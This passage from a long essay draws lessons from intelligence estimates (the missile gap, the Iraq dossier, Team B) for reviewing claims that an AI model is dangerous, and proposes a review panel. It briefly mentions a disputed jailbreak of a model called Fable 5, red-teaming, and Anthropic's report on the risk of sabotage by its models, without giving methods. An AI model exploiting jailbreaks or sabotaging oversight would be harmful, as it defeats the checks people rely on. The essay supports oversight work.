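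Several people and institutions gained from the scare. John F. Kennedy used it in his 1958 Senate and 1960 presidential campaigns. The armed services used it to ask for more money, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls the Air Force's intelligence chief the worst offender. The Air Force, which operated America's long-range bombers and missiles, often dissented from the joint estimates as too low. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, often thought they were too high. A reviewer who knows nothing about missiles can still notice when each agency's estimate would help its own budget.

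But these interests explain only a small part of the error. In the 1960 forecast in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, Air Force intelligence expected a number near the top of the 140 to 200 range, and every agency thought more than 200 was unlikely. The agencies were therefore arguing over a range of 60 missiles when all of them were at least 100 too high. The CIA was wrong too, although it had no missiles to buy and had consulted 40 outside advisers on the subject in 1958 and 1959.

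Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates board, drafted a note in February 1961 saying that the agencies had firm evidence about Soviet missile tests but only "fragmentary and equivocal" evidence about production and deployment. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt that the threat was too important for that. Defence planners needed a number and had pressed the estimators for one, though not necessarily for a high one. AI evaluators may face the same pressure when a policy requires them to say by a certain date whether a model has crossed a threshold.

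Satellite photographs eventually corrected the estimate. The United States had operated Corona spy satellites since August 1960, according to the National Security Archive. In January 1961, Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined the photographs themselves. According to Military Wiki, Gilpatric strongly believed in the missile gap, and the Soviet launchers were large enough to spot easily. The two men found none. In February, McNamara stated that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. His statement was easier to believe because it contradicted a claim that had helped his own president win.

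The CIA's director briefed Kennedy on the differing estimates in July 1960, so Kennedy knew the agencies disagreed. That does not make him a liar, because their joint figure was still far too high.

### The British dossier

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) gives ministers the agreed view of the intelligence agencies. On 24 September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons under the committee's authority. The JIC had never produced a public document before.

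*Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* (2016), part of Sir John Chilcot's official Iraq Inquiry, describes how the dossier began. Blair's office first commissioned a paper on four countries. When the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, read a draft in March 2002, he commented that it had to show why Iraq was an exceptional threat and "does not quite do this yet". Officials then advised him that the evidence would not convince the public that the threat was imminent, and the government postponed publication. Reviewers will seldom find clearer evidence of pressure, because Straw named the conclusion he needed and said the draft did not yet establish it. Ministers may ask for a persuasive policy paper, but readers should not mistake it for an intelligence assessment.

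The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original intelligence gave an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45 for moving munitions into place, but did not identify the munitions. The JIC's staff believed that it referred to short-range battlefield weapons, for which these times would be normal. They left this out of the dossier, and readers could therefore think the claim referred to long-range missiles.

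Brian Jones led the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that analysed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. His staff objected to the certainty of the draft. In *What they didn't tell us about WMD*, Jones (2006) recalls that senior officials ended the argument by citing a new top-secret report, which he calls Report X. They claimed it proved Iraq had the weapons but did not let his analysts read it. It came from "a new source on trial", and Blair heard about it before most members of the JIC knew it existed. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, withdrew it as unreliable in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

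Lord Butler, who led a review of the intelligence in 2004, concluded that Jones's concerns were justified and that the experts should have seen Report X. His statement appears in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). Jones believes that officials deliberately used the report to get an exaggerated dossier past the experts. Butler found no deliberate distortion, and MI6 had an innocent reason for secrecy, since it hoped the new source would become a major asset. But Jones points out that Butler's committee heard of nothing that made it impossible to show the experts the report.

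Report X is a warning for anyone judging a secret AI finding. An official who tells a critic "you would agree if you could see what I have seen" can win the argument even if the hidden evidence is worthless. So hidden evidence should count for little against a dissent until at least one expert who shares the dissent has read it.

Jones was wrong about some things too. *What weapons dossier should have said* (Jones, 2004) rewrites the dossier's summary to match the intelligence of the time. His version still says that Iraq was "probably" continuing to produce chemical and biological agents, though not militarily significant amounts of chemical weapons. If officials had listened to him, they would have described their belief to the public more honestly, but the belief would still have been mostly mistaken.

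The inquiries agree on much of what happened but describe it differently. Butler found that the dossier left out warnings in the JIC's secret assessments that the evidence was thin, and that publishing it under the committee's name led readers to rely on the intelligence more than was justified. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the government designed the dossier to "make the case" for urgent action, but found no evidence that Blair's office improperly influenced the text. According to the British Academy, an earlier inquiry led by the judge Lord Hutton suggested that the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, may have been "subconsciously influenced" by suggestions from Blair's press staff. Such influence would be an example of anticipation. Butler recommended that future chairmen be "demonstrably beyond influence".

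Rovner quotes emails from the press staff that are more damning than the formal findings. One staff member suggested issuing the dossier in the JIC's name because this would interest the media more. He added, "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions … come from intelligence, the better." Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". According to Index on Censorship, Butler later told Blair's biographer that this statement was the closest Blair came to the "lie direct".

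The Iraq Inquiry found that the dossier had damaged public trust in government statements based on intelligence that outsiders cannot verify. It recommended a clear separation between assessing intelligence and arguing for a policy. For an AI trigger, one office would write the finding and another would decide on the response and defend it in public. When the US Commerce Department imposed the restrictions on Fable 5 in June, it also housed CAISI, the government's testing centre.

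### Did pressure distort the American estimate?

The analysts who had assessed Iraq's weapons all told the Robb–Silberman commission that political pressure had not changed their conclusions, and the commission found no evidence that it had. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had reached the same conclusion, although he thought no CIA analysts had ever had to produce so much for such senior officials for so long.

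The executive order that created the commission did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence. The commission interviewed several policymakers, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. People who cite its finding to clear the Bush administration are therefore claiming more than the commission did.

Asking analysts whether pressure changed their minds is also a poor way to detect whether they anticipated what their superiors wanted, because they may not have noticed doing so. The commission did find signs of it. An Energy Department analyst, while denying any political pressure, said that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and disagree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some analysts at the CIA's weapons centre believed that their managers would not welcome conclusions outside the consensus.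 In a 2004 survey, 17 percent of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. Among all CIA analysts the figure was 23 percent, so the problem was not limited to those working on Iraq.

Cirincione (2005), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, calls the commission's work "half a report". He points to two analysts who had to leave the weapons centre after pressing it to reassess its claims about Iraq. One had argued, correctly, that Curveball was a fabricator, and his office director accused him of "making waves" and being "biased". The commission blamed bad management, but Cirincione sees political motives because managers had worried about how a retraction would look "downtown", which he takes to mean the White House. Both analysts objected in late 2003, after the invasion, so their treatment is evidence that the CIA resisted correcting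 its mistakes, but weak evidence that pressure caused those mistakes.

Cirincione also argues that bad management cannot explain why the estimates became so much more alarming in 2002, since the same managers had produced more cautious ones in previous years. This point is good but not decisive, because the agencies did have new evidence, however bad. They had received Curveball's reports and learned of the aluminium tubes in 2000 and 2001.

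Rovner explains the change more specifically, arguing that leaders who want to use intelligence to win a public debate press the agencies for certainty because cautious estimates are of little use to them. In 2002, the American and British governments both had to persuade a sceptical public. The White House commissioned a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May, months before the agencies began the classified estimate that would normally come first. Rovner also notes that the agencies had no new information about the amount of Iraq's chemical weapons when they raised their upper figure from 100 to 500 tons, which they based on the size of the stockpile before 1991. But analysts did have new satellite pictures, which they misread as signs of production, so pressure may not be the whole explanation for the increase either.

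His theory explains what happened next more convincingly. Once the agencies had published their conclusions, changing them would have meant admitting a mistake in public. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme, but neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered. Butler was surprised by this too. An AI company or government that announces a danger will face the same temptation to stand by its conclusion, which is a reason to schedule the next review before making the announcement.

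The Senate Intelligence Committee later examined part of what the commission had left out. Its report, *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008), compared officials' statements with the intelligence available when they made them. Bush and Secretary of State Powell had suggested that Iraq and al-Qaida were partners, or that Iraq had given al-Qaida weapons training. The committee concluded that the intelligence did not substantiate this, according to a senator's speech in Emptywheel's *Whitehouse Bush's Lies Rot the Very Fiber of Democracy* (2008). Several CIA reports and a National Intelligence Estimate had dismissed the idea of a partnership.

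Comparing statements with the intelligence behind them avoids the need to guess at motives. However, it cannot catch an official who faithfully repeats a bad estimate, and the committee published its comparison five years after the invasion. The report also didn't end the political argument. According to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee approved it by 10 votes to 5, and some Republican members sharply criticised it.

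The same comparison would be much quicker in the Fable 5 case. Someone with access to Amazon's report and the government's tests could check in an afternoon whether that evidence supported David Sacks's phrase about the "operability of a cyber weapon".

### Who gains from a claim about AI danger

Almost everyone involved in AI can gain from either kind of error.

| Who | Possible gain if people overstate the danger | Possible gain if people understate it |
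|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | A reputation for powerful models, and rules that smaller firms cannot afford | An earlier release and cheaper safeguards |
| Rival developers | Customers who leave a restricted competitor | No similar restrictions on their own models |
| Investors | Higher valuations for companies that seem far ahead, or for their rivals | No costly pause or recall |
| Security agencies | Bigger budgets and early access to models | Continued use of a model they rely on, and less attention to weak government networks |
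| Elected and appointed officials | More power, a weapon against a company they dislike, and no blame for a miss | Faster growth, friendlier companies, and no blame for having allowed a release |
| Evaluators | Attention and demand for more testing | Continued access to companies that can shut them out |
| Campaigners | Support for a pause or stricter laws | Support for deregulation or open access |

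Some of these interests are publicly documented. The most direct evidence from inside a developer is Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Meta's selective testing of Llama 4 in 2025 is a weaker example, because Meta was trying to climb a ranking, not to hide a danger.

Anthropic's interests also shifted within a few months. In June 2026, with a stock market listing ahead, it had a strong reason to call the Fable 5 jailbreak minor. In November, it filed a warning about AI-accelerated progress. Companies have to disclose risks to investors, but many investors would also be pleased to learn that a company's models are improving unusually fast.

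The government's motives in June may also have been mixed, given its fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. Senator Budd's office sent a letter asking about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The letter does not prove that anyone gave that instruction, but if officials did, it was a form of selective publication.

Amazon competed with Anthropic and was also a large investor in it. The security professionals who defended Fable 5 also had an interest, because people in their field use such models at work. Listing these interests is useful mainly because it shows that no party's word is enough by itself.

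### Why a motive does not make a claim false

Iraq had strong reasons to lie about the aluminium tubes, but it truthfully said they were for rockets. The US Army had a financial reason to play down the Soviet missile threat, but its lower estimates were closer to the truth than the Air Force's.

Bayes' rule shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and a rival company announces that it is dangerous without showing its evidence. If the rival would do this 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 60 percent of the time when it is not, the announcement raises the chance from 2 to about 3 percent, because it is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. If the rival is equally likely to make the announcement either way, the chance stays at 2 percent. A motive can make a claim worthless as evidence, but the claim counts against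 the danger only if the rival is more likely to make it when the danger is not real.

An admission that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. If a developer would admit to a danger half the time when it was real and only 2 percent of the time when it was not, an admission would raise a 2 percent chance of danger to 34 percent. But an AI company's warning may also advertise how powerful its model is. A warning is therefore more convincing when the company also takes a step that hurts its business, such as OpenAI's pause in training in August.

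All these figures are about claims whose evidence nobody else can see. Once an independent team has the evidence and can repeat the test, the rival's motives hardly matter. Attacking a person's motives, as officials did when they dismissed Katie Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", is no substitute for that independent check.

Looking for bad faith can also distract from ordinary mistakes. Perkovich (2004) wrote in *Truth or Dare* that he would "sleep much better" if lying explained the errors over Iraq. He thought the truth was worse, because intelligence agencies, legislatures, the media and think tanks had all failed to question the case for war.

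In the Fable 5 case, a reviewer with access could start by checking the dates on the drafts of the Commerce Department's order. If officials drafted it before the 11 June call from Amazon's chief executive, the jailbreak cannot have been their original reason. They might still have been right to worry about who was using Mythos 5.

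## Organising dissent through second teams, devil's advocates and red teams

Searching the files for signs of pressure mostly happens after the event, but an organisation can also arrange for people to disagree before it acts. The most ambitious way is competitive analysis, in which a second team judges the same evidence independently. The US government tried this in 1976 on the Soviet nuclear threat, but it chose a second team, known as Team B, whose members nearly all leaned the same way.

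### Team B

The people who asked for Team B had a reasonable complaint. After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, the US intelligence agencies began to underestimate them. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates, reports in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in 1964 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970. Even the Air Force, usually the most pessimistic, expected no more than 900, but the Soviet Union had 1,371. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with enough missiles to deter an attack.

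In the 1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, scientists, retired officers and other public figures, thought the agencies were still underestimating the Soviet Union. In August 1975, its chairman proposed to President Ford that a competing analysis test the official estimate. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), CIA director William Colby put the board off, but it asked again in April 1976 and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. Two of the three outside panels examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet air defences. The third, which is the panel "Team B" usually refers to, examined what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve.

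Bush chose Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, to lead Team B. In *Team B* (1986), Pipes recalls that the CIA offered him a list of mostly officers and defence scientists. He took two names from it and added seven of his own, including Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the DIA. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

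The panel's instructions had the same bias. The panel had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates held, and if so, what had gone wrong with the estimates. Nobody asked it for the best case that Soviet aims were less ambitious. Pipes asked whether he should judge between opposing views or argue for one. Officials told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make the strongest case he could.

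The panel received the data that the official analysts were using and could request more, though it had to read some of the most sensitive papers at CIA headquarters. It admitted that twelve weeks was not enough time. The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met on 5 November, when the CIA sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to argue with generals, professors and senior officials. In Pipes's account, one question left the CIA's main speaker open-mouthed and silent. In a debate like this, rank and confidence affect the outcome at least as much as evidence does. The Senate committee criticised the agencies for allowing such a mismatch.

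Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every kind of weapon and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. Garthoff later checked many of its claims about weapons. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reconstructed the accuracy of Soviet missiles from Soviet archives. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises a 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with people who had worked on Soviet defence.

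| Question | The outside panels' view in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| A mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was not holding back nuclear forces and was unlikely to | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending, and did not raise it for nine years |
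| Accuracy of the first missiles with several independently aimed warheads | Better than the official figure of about 470 metres | 650 to 700 metres |
| Did Soviet leaders seek superiority? | Yes | Yes, at least in numbers of ICBMs, partly because they feared falling behind |
| Did they think they could win a nuclear war? | Yes | Military leaders expected a catastrophe |

The accuracy figures give the distance from the target within which half the warheads should land, so a smaller number means a more dangerous missile. They come from the missile accuracy panel, not Pipes's. The Senate committee had called the technical panels' contribution "constructive", but this panel pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. After 1976, the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres, a change Podvig considers minor by itself. But they also overestimated the accuracy of the next generation of missiles,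 and Americans came to fear a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that ability in 1991, about a decade after US intelligence said it had.

Team B also treated missing evidence as a bad sign, as analysts later did with Iraq's mobile factories. American intelligence had found no Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and the team considered this ominous.

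The evidence about Soviet intentions is weaker than the count of bombers. Former officials may remember their country as more defensive than it was, and the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews was not fully satisfied with the study's findings. Garthoff was not neutral either, since he had taken part in the kind of arms control talks that Team B distrusted. Still, the interviews support Team B's claim that the Soviet Union sought superiority, a point Team B's critics often leave out.

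### The defenders' case

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members in a statement attached to the Senate report. He argued that it made sense to choose people who disagreed with earlier estimates, because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. A Team B set up in 1962, he wrote, might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased.

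Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged only the procedure and declined to decide which side was right. He argued that an estimate is good if it is accurate, and that nobody can judge the quality of an argument while ignoring its substance. Moynihan likewise proposed to judge each side by how well it predicted and explained events. That is a fair test, and records that later became available showed that Team B did badly on it.

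Mirror-imaging was nevertheless a real fault in the official estimates. American analysts who considered a few hundred missiles enough for deterrence had expected Soviet leaders to agree, which helps explain the low forecasts of the 1960s. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still recommends Team B's report for its list of such errors. That list can also help an AI evaluator, for example one who assumes that criminals will use a model the way a security researcher would.

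Howard Stoertz, who led the official side (Team A), replied to Pipes in a letter to *Commentary*. He gave the outside panels some credit for the agencies paying more attention to Soviet military doctrine in later estimates and consulting outsiders more often. This acknowledgement is more credible because he had been the panels' opponent. But he denied that the agencies had simply adopted the panels' views, and attributed their growing concern mainly to new evidence of the Soviet build-up. Pipes, by contrast, thought Team A had accepted his position on every essential point within a month of the November meeting.

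### Why a second bias does not cancel the first

Pessimistic outsiders improve an estimate only if it is too optimistic and they do not overcorrect by more than the original error. The advisory board inferred that the estimates were too optimistic because the agencies had counted too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s. But by 1976 the official figure already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and therefore the danger they posed, so a panel looking only for signs of greater danger could not find that mistake.

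A hand-picked team's conclusion is also weak evidence if its members, like a rival company, would probably have raised the alarm whether or not the danger was real. Their reasons may still be excellent, but someone has to examine them. A reader who hears only that "independent experts with full access agree" learns almost nothing, especially if the official who wanted the alarm chose the experts.

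The Senate committee concluded that the panel's composition had made the outcome "predetermined". It still considered outside review legitimate, and recommended panels that were "broadly representative" and more closely supervised. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Pipes rejected this as slander. The conduct of the exercise does not settle what the board privately wanted, but that question can stay open, because sincere people with a one-sided brief would have produced much the same report.

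Garthoff thinks a more imaginative "Team C" was needed in 1976. A simple version would have given two outside teams the same files and asked one to make the best case that the threat was greater than estimated, and the other that it was smaller. If only one team could make a convincing case, Bush would have had some evidence of which way the estimate was more likely to be wrong.

### A devil's advocate office and a Red Cell

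A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a conclusion, whatever he or she believes. Israel's military intelligence service created an office for this after Egypt and Syria attacked the country by surprise on 6 October 1973. The service had judged, in what Israelis came to call "the concept", that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

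One dissenter was Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the southern command. A few days before the attack, he wrote that an Egyptian exercise near the Suez Canal might be cover for a real crossing, but his superior did not pass the warning on. A false alarm that spring had also made warnings less welcome. Israel had gone on alert at considerable cost, and no attack had come. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had thought war unlikely then too, and being right made him harder to challenge in October.

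Yosef Kuperwasser, who once led the service's research division, describes the later arrangements in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The devil's advocate office criticises the research departments' assessments and writes papers that argue the opposite. It sends these papers directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so no middle manager can hold them back as Siman-Tov's superior did. It also writes about drastic changes that nobody expects. Its staff are experienced officers whom other analysts respect. Analysts elsewhere in the service can write their own "different opinion" memos.

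The office's direct access to the top is the most useful feature to copy. Its weakness is that readers know it has to object. If it attacks every assessment equally hard, its objections don't help anyone tell bad assessments from good ones, and busy officials will learn to skip them. The office can reduce this problem by stating how strongly it believes each objection. The office still existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023.

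The CIA's Red Cell had a looser task. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, set up this small group immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to consider possibilities that regular analysts were neglecting. It writes short, speculative papers, labelled as intended to provoke thought. In 2010 WikiLeaks published one about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

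For an AI trigger, a Red Cell might ask, "What if the jailbreak everyone is arguing about is harmless, but a foreign service has already stolen the model's weights?" A question like this can reveal a danger that the official tests would miss. It is much less useful for catching a false alarm, because a speculative paper does not check whether the original claim is true. The Red Cell had existed for a year when the agencies wrote their mistaken estimate on Iraq.

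AI companies mostly use "red team" to mean people who attack a model, for instance by trying to make it help with a cyber attack. That work produces evidence about what the model can do. Checking a trigger also requires people who challenge the finding, by looking for a fault in the test or an innocent explanation of the result. A company can have a large red team and nobody assigned to challenge its findings.

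### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method for comparing explanations and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list every plausible hypothesis, then the evidence, including expected evidence that is missing. Using a table, they check each item of evidence against every hypothesis before moving to the next item. They can drop items that fit every hypothesis, because these don't help them choose. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, check how far the result depends on one or two items, and write down what future evidence would change their minds.

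Suppose a new model's score on a hacking test jumps from 40 to 85 percent. The model may have become better at hacking, it may have seen the answers in its training data, or the scoring software may be faulty.

| Evidence | Real ability | Leaked answers | Faulty scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rose from 40 to 85 percent | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The people who ran the test are alarmed | Fits | Fits | Fits |
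| The model did as well on newly written tasks, scored by the same software | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Engineers reran 30 attacks that the software had marked as successful, and 28 worked | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

The jump and the alarm don't help distinguish between the explanations, even though they would dominate any news story. The other two results each count against one innocent explanation. None of the evidence counts against real ability, so that explanation ranks first under this method.

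But counting conflicts ignores how strong they are, and it ignores base rates. Suppose that leaked answers cause 80 percent of such jumps, and real ability and faulty scoring cause 10 percent each. A model with leaked answers might still do well on the new tasks 20 percent of the time, because they resemble the old ones, while the other two explanations predict that result 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the rerun would go this well 90 percent of the time if the ability is real or the answers leaked, and 5 percent of the time if the scoring is faulty. If the two results are independent under each explanation, the chance of real ability is

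(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05) = 35 percent.

Leaked answers remain the likeliest explanation, at 63 percent. The table is a good way to find out which test to run next, and a poor way to decide what is probably true. (A 35 percent chance would still justify action if a miss costs at least twice as much as a false alarm.)

Dhami, Belton and Mandel, in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

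In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported that analysts using the method judged better which information was useful, but were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61 percent.

The problem was artificial, with tidy numbers and no pressure from superiors, so the method may work better on a messy question where analysts would otherwise consider only one explanation. But an agency should not treat a completed table as proof that its conclusion is sound.

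### What experiments on dissent have found

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of MBA students work on a business case in one of three ways. Some groups simply discussed the case until they agreed. Others used devil's advocacy, in which half the group attacked the other half's proposal. The rest used dialectical inquiry, in which half the group built a rival proposal on opposite assumptions and the two halves then debated the proposals.

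Both kinds of structured conflict produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out good assumptions. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again, so people may abandon a useful method because it is unpleasant. The study only modestly supports using these methods on secret evidence, because a business case has no single right answer and the students had no careers at stake.

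An assigned critic seems to work less well than a sincere one. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to dissent. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better ideas. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that an assigned advocate led people to think of more support for what they already believed. An organisation that has a sincere dissenter should therefore protect that person before it appoints a devil's advocate. The officials who overruled Brian Jones's branch over the British dossier already had sincere dissenters with the right expertise.

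Other experiments help show when people should talk to each other. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see others' answers before revising their own. Those students' answers grew more alike, but the group's accuracy did not improve. Someone who saw only the final answers could have mistaken this agreement for strong evidence.

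Discussion can help, though. In a two-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to forecast world events alone or in teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) reports that the teams were more accurate. Team members shared information and reasons but did not have to agree on one answer. Each gave an individual forecast, and the researchers combined these mathematically.

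It is harder to say whether such methods beat the agencies' own agreed reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded forecasts, and found the market more accurate. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five analysts had to convert them into probabilities. Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data and found that these analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. He also found that their readings of the reports closely followed their personal opinions, so the reports' apparent inaccuracy may partly have come from how the analysts interpreted them.

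An AI panel that waits for consensus could wait a very long time, because argument may not produce agreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk brought together 169 people, about half of them subject experts and half forecasters with excellent records. They gave their own estimates, then spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 percent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 percent.

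### A panel for AI danger findings

The Robb–Silberman commission recommended that intelligence agencies make alternative hypotheses a normal part of analysis and set up offices for independent work. But in its chapter on terrorism, it criticised the agencies for failing to "warn with one voice", because the CIA and a newer centre were competing over who should issue alerts. Agencies can do both if analysts argue over the evidence and one office then issues the warning, with the disagreement attached. A small standing panel could do this for AI triggers.

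The panel might have nine members, with no single agency or company choosing a majority. Before opening the secret file, each member uses public information alone to estimate how likely the danger is, and writes the estimate down. If all nine estimates are above 70 percent, or all are below 5 percent, whoever set up the panel should change some of the members. Moynihan was right that the losing side will call any panel biased, but others can check that accusation against the recorded estimates.

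Mixed starting points matter because people with different experience can read the same evidence very differently. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), officials in 2011 gave President Obama estimates ranging from about 40 to 95 percent for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, told the president that the doubters had the same information as everyone else. They had been through the intelligence failure over Iraq, while the most confident analysts had spent years successfully hunting al-Qaida.

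Every panel member should get the same evidence at the same time, including negative results, discarded runs and tests of rival models. Officials should not be able to win an argument with a document that only some members may read, as they did with Report X. If one document is too sensitive for the whole panel, the panel should say how its conclusion would change without it.

**Estimates before discussion.** Members then write down, before any discussion, a new probability, their reasons and the result that would change their minds. Next, two members present the strongest case that the danger is greater than the finding claims, and two present the strongest case that it is smaller. Preferably, all four believe what they are arguing. Analysts who made the original finding answer questions, and they should be the most knowledgeable ones available, however junior, with senior colleagues beside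 them. After the discussion, everyone writes a second estimate. The panel keeps both sets so that a later reviewer can see whether members changed their minds for a reason or merely followed the chair.

Panel members have fixed terms, and nobody can remove them for disagreeing. A dissent goes to the decision-maker in the dissenter's own words, because in 2002 the doubts about Curveball grew milder each time someone summarised them. Staff who ran the tests can write to the panel without asking their managers.

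**Published counts.** The panel should vote on whether the probability of danger is above the line for action, instead of whether the model is "dangerous". Suppose the nine final estimates are 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent. Eight members think the model is probably safe, so a headline could accurately report that "experts reject danger by eight to one". But it would be misleading, because seven members put the probability above 4.8 percent, which is the line for action when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

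The panel could publish the vote, the median and the range without revealing a source or an exploit. Counts without names also make it harder to punish individuals. The agencies made the mistake of omitting the count in January 1977. According to a cover note published by the U.S. State Department, a new estimate of Soviet aims set out two lines of argument without requiring the agencies' chiefs to define their own positions. The estimate helped readers understand the argument but didn't show how much support each side had.

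Publishing early also limits the damage from leaks. Newspapers began reporting on Team B while it was still at work, and later stories were garbled and one-sided. Pipes had suggested that the CIA and the advisory board issue a short official statement, but they refused.

All this takes time, and the delay could cause a miss. With the files ready, nine people could probably finish in two or three days, and a short pause on the model could cover those days. In a faster emergency, officials should act first and convene the panel the next morning. The panel would also need a record of its past estimates, scored against what later became known, or nobody would know whether it was any better than the officials it checks.

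Some AI bodies already do parts of this. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly collected individual forecasts from experts with differing views and published how widely the forecasts vary. In August 2025, the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with no more than two members from any one country or institution. Both panels work mainly from public evidence. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has inside access, and its job is to find holes in the company's safety arguments. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with the team's critique and a second opinion from METR. The team can see far more than a public panel can, but it works for the company whose conclusion it criticises.

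## Letting outside evaluators see company secrets

In a high-access review, a company lets outsiders read confidential records, interview staff and publish their conclusions. The aim is to combine an insider's view of the evidence with an outsider's independence. The most ambitious one so far is by METR, the nonprofit that gave a second opinion on Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

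### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied training records, headcount, staff surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

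METR called this access unprecedented, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR could therefore check the conclusions Anthropic drew from those models' benchmark scores but could not rerun the benchmarks.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data.

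METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. Under an approach to transparency that METR had published on 14 October, METR kept the rights to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The second right is more valuable, because without it readers could not tell a report that had lost a few unimportant trade secrets from one that had lost its main evidence.

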